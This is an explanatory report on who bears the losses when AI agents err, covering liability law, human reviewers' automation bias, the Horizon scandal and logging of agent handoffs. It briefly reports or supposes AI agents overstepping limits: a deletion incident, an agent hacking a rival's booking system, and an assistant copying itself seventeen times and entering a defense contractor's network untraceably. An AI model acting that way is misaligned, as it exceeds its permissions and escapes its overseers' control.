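The division of fault matters most when one company is insolvent, which here means it has no money and no insurance. Suppose a court awards an applicant $100,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the vendor and 40% to the travel company.

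| Who can pay | Applicant collects if each company owes only its share | Applicant collects under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Only the travel company | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Only the vendor | $60,000 | $100,000 |

The act doesn't create joint and several liability, but it preserves any that existing law permits. Which column applies would therefore depend on Colorado's existing rules for the particular claim.

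The choice also affects which vendor the travel company hires. If each company owes only its own share, the travel company pays $40,000 whether or not its vendor is solvent, so it has no financial reason to check whether the vendor could pay. Under joint and several liability, an insolvent vendor would cost it another $60,000. If the chance of such a judgment is 5% a year, the travel company could justify paying up to $3,000 more a year for a vendor with enough insurance. It can also find out whether a vendor could pay much more easily than a job applicant can.

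### Developer liability in Congress

Stanciuc reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, so it matters more whom an injured person can sue. Several proposals in Congress would make this clearer, and most of them identify the companies that develop AI as the ones to sue.

The broadest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on November 19, 2026. It would set federal safety requirements for the most advanced AI models and let states adopt stronger ones (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call its liability rules "ambitious" because developers would be liable for unintended actions that their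 models take against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The PocketOS deletion shows the appeal of such a rule and its main weakness. A claim against Anthropic, which supplied the model, would have given the car rental businesses a defendant with plenty of money. But PocketOS and Railway could both have prevented the loss more cheaply than Anthropic could, at least in that instance.

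A wrong refund decision is less clearly an "unintended action". The travel company intends its agent to refuse some claims, so Congress would have to decide whether a refusal that misapplies the policy is unintended or is an intended action done badly. The definition of "developer" would also matter. If it excludes a vendor that builds an agent on another company's model, the model company could be liable for a fault that the vendor introduced.

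Representative Lori Trahan's October draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (press release, Targeted News Service), takes a similar approach to harm by agents. The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy is narrower in subject but covers more parties. Under it, both the operators and the developers of AI agents would face civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Those liable could include a travel company whose agent broke into a rival's booking system.

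Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed their training data and evaluation methods, while doctors and lawyers who use AI would stay liable to their clients. Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project advised on the draft and tentatively endorsed it, but VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* quotes his objection that a developer could simply accept liability and keep its specifications secret.

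The RISE Act makes the most sense when the professional can check the AI's work. It wouldn't cover the refund desk, because its protection doesn't apply to nonprofessional uses.

### Vendor or deploying firm?

A vendor can sometimes see a problem that no single customer can. Suppose a screening tool advances 12% of younger applicants to an interview and 10% of equally qualified older ones. An employer with 100 applicants in each group would expect to interview 12 younger and 10 older applicants, a difference that could easily be chance. A vendor with 100,000 in each group would see 12,000 and 10,000, a difference too large to attribute to chance. If only employers were liable, the vendor would have less reason to look for this pattern, even though it is best able to find it. However, the vendor needs its customers' data and applicants' ages to do so, and customers may have good privacy reasons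 for refusing to share either.

A vendor can also fix a shared fault for every client firm at once. But the deploying firm chooses what the agent does, what it can access and how often someone checks its work. It may be the only party that knows, for example, that its refund policy changed last week. The example below assumes that 100 firms use the same agent and that each fault would cost the firms' customers a total of $1 million a year.

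| Fault | Cost for the vendor to prevent it everywhere | Cost for all 100 firms to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads dates in any refund policy | $150,000 | $800,000 |
| Firms give the agent outdated policies | $600,000 | $100,000 |

Making either side liable for everything would prevent both losses, because even the expensive precautions cost less than $1 million. But if only the firms were liable, they would spend $650,000 more than necessary on the date problem. If only the vendor were liable, it would spend $500,000 more than necessary checking other companies' policies, and it would pass that cost on in its price.

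In principle, the firms and the vendor could contract around a bad rule. If the law made the firms liable for misread dates, they could pay the vendor to deal with the problem and cover any losses. Vendors' standard terms suggest this rarely happens for smaller customers.

A fixed percentage for each side would not solve the problem either. Suppose another fix would cost the vendor $500,000 and prevent $1 million of losses. If the vendor always paid 40% of losses, the fix would save the vendor only $400,000, so the vendor would skip it. If skipping the fix raised the vendor's share to 80%, the fix would save the vendor $800,000, so the vendor would make it. Colorado's relative-fault rule can have this effect if courts can work out who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

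Working that out takes experts and documents, and nobody will pay for either over a $300 refund. It makes more sense to let an ordinary customer like the traveler collect everything from the travel company, whose name she knows and whose promises she relied on. The travel company can then argue with the vendor about thousands of refunds at once. A direct claim against the vendor matters more for people like the job applicants in *Mobley*, who face the same tool at one employer after another, and for anyone with a claim against a firm that has run out of money.

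## What remaining and rehired workers take on

The clerks who stay at the refund desk can bear losses even if nobody sues the travel company or its vendor. They may have to check the agent's decisions and correct its mistakes on top of their old duties. If they miss a mistake, they may take the blame and lose a bonus or their job. Some workers, mainly those with professional licenses, can also face fines or a ban from practice.

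Extra work costs the clerks money only if they do it for free. If an hourly clerk stays late to fix wrong refunds, the company pays for the time. If a salaried clerk works an extra half hour a day without pay, and that time is worth $25 an hour, the clerk loses about $3,100 over 250 working days. The company does not record this as a cost of the agent.

Companies may underestimate how much checking an agent needs. *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026) cites a July survey of US hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half. Of those whose organizations had cut jobs because of AI and later reinstated them, 38% said the roles needed more human oversight and quality control than they had expected. Robert Half makes money by filling jobs, so it has an interest in that result.

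### What a clerk can check in 72 seconds

If a clerk has to approve 400 of the agent's decisions in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks. Comparing a decision with the customer's ticket and the refund policy takes about five minutes, so she could properly check only about 96 of the 400. Her signature on a decision is therefore weak evidence that she checked it.

People worked at roughly this pace in one large experiment. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures and told them an AI system had copied the figures from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in them. Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three figures and 48 seconds on each of the other seven.

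The table applies their results to the clerk, assuming that 1% of her 400 decisions, or four a day, are wrong.

| Kind of error | Share that participants caught | Wrong decisions the clerk would approve each day |
|---|---|---|
| A mistyped figure | 82% | 0.7 |
| A figure from the wrong year or category | 77% | 0.9 |
| A figure that breaks the rules on what to count | 31% | 2.8 |

An agent that misreads the refund policy makes the kind of error shown in the last row. At that rate, the clerk would sign about 690 wrong decisions a year, which would cost customers $207,000 at $300 per decision.

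A trained clerk should do better than these participants, who were online workers given a short tutorial. But the participants had good reason to stay alert, because four of the seven figures that counted toward their scores were wrong, while a clerk who finds one mistake in every hundred decisions may stop expecting any.

Reviewers also reject correct answers. One figure in the experiment was right for a technical reason, and participants handled it correctly only 21% of the time. If the clerk wrongly overturned 1% of the agent's 396 correct decisions, she would add about four mistakes a day, as many as the agent made.

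Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but the bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors. Participants who took longer also missed fewer errors after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero, so a slower quota alone may not be enough.

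Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, got better results by combining pay with feedback. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions, most of them with access to a chatbot that the researchers had set to be wrong on some questions. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In the second, a 30-second limit per question cut the share of correct answers from 52% to 39%. People followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often with the limit as without it.

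In the third experiment, some participants were paid 20 cents and given a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after every question whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers when they consulted it, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. That is a large improvement, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback. A refund clerk gets little feedback because most wrongly refused customers never complain.

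The direction of an error may matter too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, education experts revised scores on student work that the researchers had deliberately set too high or too low. When a score was too low, the experts' final marks were 22% further from the fair mark if the score was labelled as an AI's than if it was labelled as a person's. The researchers found no such difference for scores that were too high. If refund clerks behave similarly, they will be worst at correcting wrong refusals, which are the mistakes that hurt customers.

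### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it.

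Her first case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the reactor's cooling water. A relief valve then opened as designed but jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a key tank, so operators relied on an indirect reading, which was wrong. They decided there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

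Newspapers blamed "human error". The operators had made mistakes, but the control room gave them false information, and managers had known about the clogging for weeks without shutting down the reactor. Elish objects that the coverage focused on the people nearest the controls and much less on those who had designed and run the system.

Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning came back, as if he had done something wrong.

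Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. Elish also cites research showing that pilots' skills and attention decline as automation takes over more of the flying. American news reports nevertheless led with the pilots' failure to understand what was happening.

On May 21, 2026, 17 years after the crash, a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The court found the companies "solely and entirely responsible", as Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reports, and fined each €225,000. A lower court had acquitted both in 2023, and both said they would appeal to France's highest court. The head of the victims' association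 said the verdict had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots.

The worker closest to a failure does not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not tell unless a patient reported pain. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely reported accidents in which the operator could see that something was wrong but was poorly placed to fix it.

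Wrong refusals at the refund desk would probably be discovered slowly, as the Therac-25 overdoses were, so the public might well blame the company or its software. Inside the company, the clerk is more exposed to blame because her name is on every approval. But Elish studied public perceptions of blame and did not examine company discipline or legal liability.

Experiments on blame offer some support for this worry. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged invented cases in which a person told an AI system to make money, or the AI told the person, and the one instructed decided to do it by hacking banks. Participants put more blame on whichever did the hacking. At the refund desk, a clerk who sends each payment herself might therefore get more blame than one who only monitors an agent that sends them. But the result may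 not carry over, because hacking a bank is deliberate and missing an error is not. Nguyen and colleagues also found that when mock jurors could no longer assign fault to the AI, they shifted it toward the victim or the AI's user in 26 of 95 answers, and a clerk could be that user.

### Dismissal, damages and fines

Employers rarely use their right to recover losses from careless employees, partly because it seldom pays. Suppose the clerk approved the batch of refunds that sent $2 million to strangers. If she has $30,000 in savings and the lawsuit costs $40,000, the company loses money even if it wins. She would also defend herself by showing that she had 72 seconds for each decision, and customers' lawyers could use that evidence against the company. Other clerks might respond to the lawsuit by demanding higher pay or refusing to sign anything.

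Dismissing her is much cheaper. If she earned $45,000 a year and needs four months to find another job, she loses $15,000 in pay, before any unemployment benefits. The company recovers none of its $2 million this way, and her replacement will make similar mistakes if the quota stays at 400.

Licensed workers can face penalties that an employer does not control. The best-documented examples are lawyers who file court papers citing cases that an AI system invented. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

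Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that any party had relied on invented material. Some of these parties had no lawyer, and in a few decisions nobody confirmed that the party had used AI, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers.

The quarterly numbers fell from 462 at the start of 2026 to 435 and then 376. By late November, Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter. At that pace the quarter would end with about 200, although he may not yet have found all the recent decisions. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. Lawyers still need to check AI output, since UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which specialized legal research tools made things up at rates of 17% to 33%.

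The penalties range from modest fines to losing a client:

- A tribunal ordered an Ontario lawyer to pay C$31,150 in costs to the profession's regulator. An expert told Law Times, for *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026), that this was the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.
- A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing his clients in an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.
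- A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. The lawyer received a fine and a referral to the state bar, as Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports.

Most of these lawyers were not in a moral crumple zone, because they could have prevented the mistakes they answered for. A lawyer can look up a case before citing it and can refuse to file a brief that nobody has checked.

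A Delaware case is closer to the refund clerk's position. A local lawyer said he had received a brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken the rules of conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge seems to have accepted that a lawyer with little time to check deserved a lighter penalty.

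Courts can also penalize a lawyer without penalizing the firm. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. His firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff, and he led its AI subcommittee. The judge made him pay $2,500 personally but did not penalize the firm.

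That result is fair if the firm gave its lawyers enough time to follow the policy. The same reasoning would be much less fair at the refund desk. A travel company could tell its clerks in writing to check every decision carefully, set a quota of 400 decisions a day, and then cite the policy when something went wrong.

### When companies bring people back

Ford and Klarna are the best-known companies to have returned to human workers after relying on AI. Bussewitz reports that in June 2026 Ford said it had "hired or promoted" 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools fell short of expectations. An unknown number of the 350 already worked at Ford, though some headlines treat them all as new hires. The figure also does not show how many, if any, had earlier lost their jobs to AI. Ford still credits AI with part of its improvement in quality.

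Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting customer service workers again in 2025, after its chief executive admitted that it had gone too far in replacing them with a chatbot. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was directly hiring a "small number" of highly skilled people and needed human agents for complex and sensitive cases. These jobs may be better than the old ones, but there are fewer of them, and they may not go to the workers who were replaced.

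Surveys suggest that reversals are common, but most come from companies that sell hiring services or advice to employers.

| Company | What it sells | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| SHL | Employment tests | 16% of workers in the US and UK said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back |
| Robert Half | Staffing | 32% of US hiring managers whose organizations had cut jobs because of AI said they later reinstated the same or similar roles |
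| Forrester | Research and advice | 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI |
| Gartner | Research and advice | 20% of 321 customer service leaders had cut staff while adopting AI |

SHL's result is hard to believe as an estimate for all workers. Its survey of 2,036 people put the US share at 19.1%. If that were true of everyone on US payrolls, employers would have replaced and then invited back nearly one worker in five. But Hong reports that employers attributed 121,401 job cuts to AI from January through October 2026, which is fewer than one job in a thousand. Some respondents may have counted a change of duties as being replaced, or people who had been replaced and invited back may have been more likely to take the survey.

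Forrester also expects companies to quietly reverse half of all layoffs attributed to AI, with the jobs returning offshore or at much lower pay. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) concludes that workers will bear the cost of the correction. That would be true if the forecast proved right, and a job that returns offshore does not help the clerk who lost it. But *The AI boomerang effect* (TechSpot, 2026) traces the forecast to a report from late 2025, so the forecast is not evidence of what companies have paid since then.

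Among the returning workers in SHL's survey, 51% wanted a substantial raise, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security, and 40% wanted to know how the company would use AI in their role. It is unclear how many got any of these terms. Bussewitz does not report what Ford or Klarna pays the workers they brought in, and notes that companies don't always announce such reversals.

A rehired refund clerk has some bargaining power if the agent has just failed and she knows how to fix the problem. Brooks Holtom, a management professor interviewed by Bussewitz, suggests asking for a one-year renewable contract with a payment if the company ends the job early. The payment would make the company bear part of the cost if it replaced her too soon a second time.

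### Reviewers with time and authority

Checking an AI system's work can be a better job than the one the worker had before. Holtom suggests that a returning retail worker could audit a chatbot's conversations, recommend improvements and perhaps get a raise. Some of Ford's 350 engineers were promoted, which suggests that some workers gain authority this way, though it is unclear how much their pay rose.

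The reviewer needs enough time and the right cases. Suppose the refund clerk stops skimming all 400 decisions and spends five minutes on each of the 80 riskiest, such as large refusals or claims under a rule that customers keep complaining about. That takes six hours and 40 minutes. If those 80 include three of the day's four mistakes and she catches 90% of them, she corrects 2.7 mistakes a day, compared with 1.2 if she skims everything and catches 31%. But if the company picks the 80 no better than chance, they will include an average of 0.8 mistakes, and she will correct about 0.7. The company would also have to review a random sample to find out how well it picks the risky cases.

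A worker who reviews only the cases an AI agent is unsure about may still miss many of its mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. When people were shown the model's answer itself and it was wrong, they adopted it more than half the time.

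The clerk might therefore do better if she decided each case before seeing the agent's decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the known ways to reduce overreliance. It also recommends requiring reviewers to give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the system, keeping their workload manageable, and auditing a sample of their approvals for rubber-stamping. These steps slow review, and a company that adopted the agent mainly to save on wages may not want to pay for the extra time.

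A reviewer also needs the power to change the result. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people monitored a simulated drone in ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible responses, but an AI system left some participants with only four, two or one. A person with only one option can't prevent a mistake, however closely she watches. The paper recommends designing oversight so that reviewers have the knowledge and control that moral responsibility requires.

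The refund clerk needs that control over more than the claim she is reviewing. If she finds that the agent has misread the rule on missed connections, she could reverse that refusal, but the agent would make the same mistake on the next such claim. If she also had the authority to pause all missed-connection decisions until someone fixed the error, she could prevent further losses. It would then be reasonable to hold her responsible if she saw the pattern and did nothing.

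## Contractors behind the agents and errors that cannot be traced

The refund clerk works for the company whose agent she checks, so she knows whom to tell when the agent makes a mistake. Many other people whose work AI agents depend on are employed by a different company or have no employer. The table shows a typical arrangement for each kind of contracted worker, though some companies employ these people directly.

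| Worker | Who usually pays | Who usually decides how the work is done |
|---|---|---|
| Data labeler, who marks examples that an AI model learns from | A labeling company or an online work platform | The AI company that ordered the labels |
| Content moderator, who removes banned posts | An outsourcing company | The social media company |
| Remote operator, who takes over when a robot or vehicle gets stuck | A staffing or outsourcing company | The firm that runs the machines |
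| Outside reviewer, who takes the cases an agent can't settle | A call center | The deploying firm or the vendor |
| Person hired online for a single errand | Whoever is behind the agent's account, through a platform | The agent |

The company that pays these workers can dismiss them, and in practice the company that sets the rules often can too, because a supplier that loses its contract has no work to give them. *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* (Ahmad, 2026) mentions more than 1,000 data workers in Kenya who lost their jobs after Meta ended its contract with their employer, Sama.

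Sana Ahmad, who studies outsourced work at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, also describes a case in which workers got a new employer but remained under the same control. In 2020 the IT services company Cognizant stopped moderating content for Meta, partly because of bad publicity about conditions at its Arizona center. Meta also controlled the job so closely, through its own work software and algorithmic management, that Cognizant could not move into more valuable parts of the business. In Hyderabad, India, Cognizant transferred most of the workers to another large subcontractor. Ahmad says the new employer in such a transfer typically keeps the same surveillance, low pay and poor prospects.

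Workers in these chains often don't know which global company they are serving or where their instructions come from, partly because of nondisclosure agreements. Ahmad worries that they can't tell where to apply pressure for better conditions. The same secrecy could keep them from reporting mistakes. For example, a guide for data labelers might misstate the travel company's rule on missed connections. A labeler who once worked for an airline might notice, but she could tell only her supervisor, who may not know what the labels are for. If the project has moved to another subcontractor by the time the agent starts refusing valid claims, the people who remember the guide may no longer be working on it.

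That is a prediction, since Ahmad writes about working conditions and does not measure errors. Some secrecy is justified because it protects customers' data and can shield moderators from harassment. A client that wanted to hear about faults could give every labeler a way to report them without revealing the client's name.

### The Horizon case

The best-documented example of a firm making contractors pay for a software error predates AI agents. The UK's state-owned Post Office had more than 11,000 branches, and self-employed subpostmasters ran many of them, often inside their own shops. From about 2000 they had to use Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu operated. Horizon was conventional software that followed rules written by people, but it could report that money was missing when none was.

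About 550 people, nearly all of them subpostmasters, sued the Post Office. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), a High Court ruling in the case, describes how a subpostmaster closed each four- or five-week trading period. She counted the cash and stock and typed in the totals. If Horizon showed £5,000 and she had £4,900, she had to put £100 of her own money in the till. If the gap was over £150, she could pay at once or "settle centrally", which meant asking the Post Office for time to pay. She could not open for the next period until she had completed a statement based on Horizon's figures. Horizon had no button for disputing them, and a Fujitsu witness said this was deliberate. She could call a helpline, but Horizon did not record the dispute.

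The older contract considered in *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) made a subpostmaster "responsible for all losses caused through his own negligence, carelessness or error", so she owed nothing unless she or an assistant had caused the loss. A version used in the 2010s made her liable for almost any loss, whoever was at fault, except for some crimes by outsiders. Fraser held that this clause was "onerous and unusual" and that new subpostmasters had "precisely zero" influence over the terms.

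Even under the harsher contract, the Post Office had to show that money was missing, and a shortfall that existed only in the accounts because of a bug did not count. In practice, it treated Horizon's figure as proof and demanded payment unless the subpostmaster could show that she wasn't responsible.

A subpostmaster rarely had the evidence to show what had caused a shortfall. Her transaction records were available for only 42 days, later 60. The only record of keystrokes was in audit data held by Fujitsu, which charged the Post Office for requests. The Post Office also relied on Fujitsu to find out whether a bug had caused a shortfall. Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without telling the subpostmaster, and some of those changes looked as though she had made them. Fujitsu kept no logs of its most powerful user accounts before 2009. From then until July 2015, the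 logs showed when someone had signed in and out but not what they had done.

One of the claimants, Mrs. Stubbs, had 27 years' experience when the Post Office suspended her and locked her out of her branch. Fraser found that the "investigation" of her shortfalls seemed to consist only of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit" (quoted in Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025).

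Other people at Fujitsu knew that Horizon had faults. In 2006 an employee wrote that one had "been around for years" and affected a number of branches most weeks. Fraser found that bugs had caused shortfalls on numerous occasions and that the original Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". In July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive asked for a report on one critic's allegations, and the same day a senior colleague told staff to stop work on it.

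The Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters as well as claiming money from them. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*, and some went to prison. Others went bankrupt. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* reports that Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, criticized the Post Office and its lawyers for an "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" to many compensation claims. The inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) adds that some people died before they received any money.

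By July 31, 2026, redress schemes had paid about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 claimants, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). That is an average of about £125,000 each. The government's *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026) shows that running the schemes had cost another £126.1 million in legal fees by the end of June, not counting the claimants' own lawyers. Hyde (2026) writes in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* that legal costs and repayments to litigation funders took a significant part of the settlements.

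The government is the Post Office's only shareholder, so taxpayers have ended up bearing much of the loss that first fell on subpostmasters. In June 2026 a committee of MPs was still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately".

The subpostmasters' contracts made it easy for the Post Office to collect shortfalls from them, though being contractors did not by itself cause their losses, since a few of the claimants were Post Office employees. If a branch is £2,000 short and a proper investigation would cost £500, a firm that can collect the £2,000 anyway has no financial reason to investigate. For years, the people who paid could not fix the bugs, as Fujitsu could, or demand answers, as the Post Office could.

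A delivery company could repeat this by letting an AI agent decide which parcels were missing and taking their value out of self-employed couriers' pay. The couriers might find it easier to convince a court, because most people have seen a chatbot make something up. They would still need the agent's records to show that it had done so in their case.

### A wrong address in a chain of agents

Subpostmasters at least knew that the software came from one supplier. An AI agent can pass part of its work to another company's agent, which can pass it on again. In a blog post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Anita Srinivasan points out that the deploying firm may not know which agents took part, because its agent chose them during the task.

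A person may do the last step of an AI agent's task. On a website called RentAHuman, AI agents post errands, such as checking that a shop's address exists, then choose people from their profiles and pay them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up within weeks, by the platform's own count, though this count doesn't show how many have done any work.

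Suppose a customer tells the travel company that a hotel at 41 Mill Street has closed. The company's agent asks a vendor's agent to check. The vendor's agent pays someone $12 to photograph a building and report whether it is open. The photograph shows a locked, empty building at 14 Mill Street. The vendor's agent reports the hotel closed, and the travel company's agent cancels 40 bookings worth $20,000, even though the hotel is still open.

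The person went to number 14 instead of number 41. The travel company's agent may have sent the wrong number, the vendor's agent may have changed it, or she may have gone to the wrong door. If she went to the address she was given, she did nothing wrong. Nobody had told her to look for a hotel, so she had no reason to wonder why the building looked like a disused shop.

If the hotel takes its bookings through a wholesaler and has no contract with the travel company, it has to prove that a particular party's carelessness probably caused its loss. With no records and three equally likely explanations, it can show only a one-in-three chance against each party. When all the defendants were careless and only one caused the harm, some American courts make each defendant prove that it wasn't the cause, but here two of the three may have done nothing wrong. California's AB 316 stops the companies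 from blaming their AI's autonomy, but the hotel would still have to prove whose agent swapped the digits.

The hotel could seek compensation without tracing the error. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, suggest that a firm could be liable for carelessly choosing its AI agent, and for careless supervision once that agent starts choosing others. The hotel could argue that the travel company should never have let an agent cancel 40 bookings because of one photograph, and that a phone call to the hotel would have caught the error wherever it began. If the travel company had to pay, it would want the records to recover the money from the vendor.

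If the person did go to the wrong door, the hotel would also need to know whom she was working for. An AI agent can't be her employer, but the vendor, the platform or perhaps the travel company could be. The JURIST commentary argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee. Courts disagree even about ordinary app work. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, while an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026.

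Dividing work this finely can also hide a crime. In the commentary's example, an agent asks one person to report when somebody leaves a building each morning, another to photograph an address, and a third to note which car is parked outside. None of them knows that together they are helping a stalker. Only a record that connects the three errands would reveal the crime.

### What to record at each handoff

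Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log entry whenever one agent passes work to another. Each entry would identify the agent and its developer, and record the instructions the agent received and the output it produced. The hotel case suggests a few additions.

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted, who built it and which firm was using it | Whether the vendor's agent or yet another company's posted the errand |
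| The instruction as sent and as received, with the time | Where 41 became 14 |
| The version of the model and its settings | Whether other tasks might have the same fault |
| What the agent had permission to do | Whether the travel company had agreed to outside hiring |
| The errand as the person saw it, and the answer | Whether she went where the errand sent her |
| Any check made before the final action | Whether anyone called the hotel |

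The messages show what each agent actually received and sent, which makes them better evidence than an agent's own explanation.

### Identifying the agent

A log that names the wrong agent leads to the wrong company. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. The logs show that an agent calling itself a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

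Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. One, "thin" identity, connects an agent's action to a human or company behind it, much as banks must identify their customers. The hotel needs only thin identity, because a verified link to the travel company or the vendor would give it somebody to sue.

"Thick" identity means identifying which collection of AI models, copies and memories acts as a single agent with consistent goals, so that the law can penalize the agent itself. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to identical twins, one of whom gets blamed for whatever either does. Punishing the blamed twin won't change the other's behavior if the other doesn't care about her. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need thick identity because people can't foresee or supervise everything a capable agent does.

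They propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", to provide both. AI agents would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Its actions would count legally only if they carried its secure digital certificate, and the AI manager could give other agents limited permission to use that certificate. The agents would need the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid damages and to share control only with agents that had the same goals.

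The certificate is the more convincing half of the proposal. It would have shown who hired the photographer but not where the digits changed, so the hotel would still need the messages. Disciplining agents through their assets is less convincing, because an A-corp that owned little could not pay damages. Its human owners would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but the hotel would again have to prove carelessness.

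Arbel and colleagues also doubt that voluntary adoption will be enough. Anyone who uses AI agents risks being liable for them, and so has some reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace.

### Do digital chains leave better records?

A chain of agents should arguably be easier to investigate than a chain of people, because agents mostly communicate in text that a computer can save automatically. If a clerk had read the hotel's address to a call center over the phone, there would probably be no record of the swapped digits, and injured builders rarely have a transcript of what one subcontractor told another. If each of the refund desk's 200,000 yearly decisions involved five handoffs of 10 kilobytes each, a full record would be about 10 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a year to store.

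Much of the technology exists. Srinivasan lists published conventions for logging agents' actions, protocols from Anthropic and Google that let agents and tools from different companies work together, and a US standards project on agent identity announced in February 2026. But she finds no legal duty to use them. For now, she writes, exchanges between agents are typically unlogged and hard to reconstruct.

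The Horizon case supports both sides of this argument. The system was digital from the start, and Fujitsu's internal error reports were among the best evidence the subpostmasters had. Fraser called them "a very good means of getting at the truth". But the subpostmasters had to bring a large lawsuit to see them, nearly two decades after Horizon was introduced. Fujitsu disclosed about 5,000 more entries from its log of known errors in September 2019, months after the trial ended.

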